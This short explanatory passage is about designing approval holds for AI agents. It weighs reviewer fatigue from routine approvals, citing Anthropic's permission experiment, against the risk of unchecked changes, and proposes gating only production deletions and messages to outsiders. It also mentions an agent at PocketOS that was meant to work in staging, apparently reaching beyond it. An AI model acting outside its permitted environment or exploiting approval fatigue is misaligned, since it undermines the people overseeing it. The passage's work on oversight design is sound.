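When changes are held for approval, an agent that has to change a setting, see what happens and then choose the next step can't continue until someone releases the first change. If every change is held, the reviewer faces another long queue of routine approvals, and the testers in Anthropic's permission experiment caught fewer dangerous commands as the prompts piled up. A company could let agents make changes freely in a staging environment, where a mistake does little harm, and hold only production deletions and messages to outsiders for approval. The agent at PocketOS was supposed to be working in staging, so the software has to use its own records to determine which system a command will reach, rather than rely on the agent.
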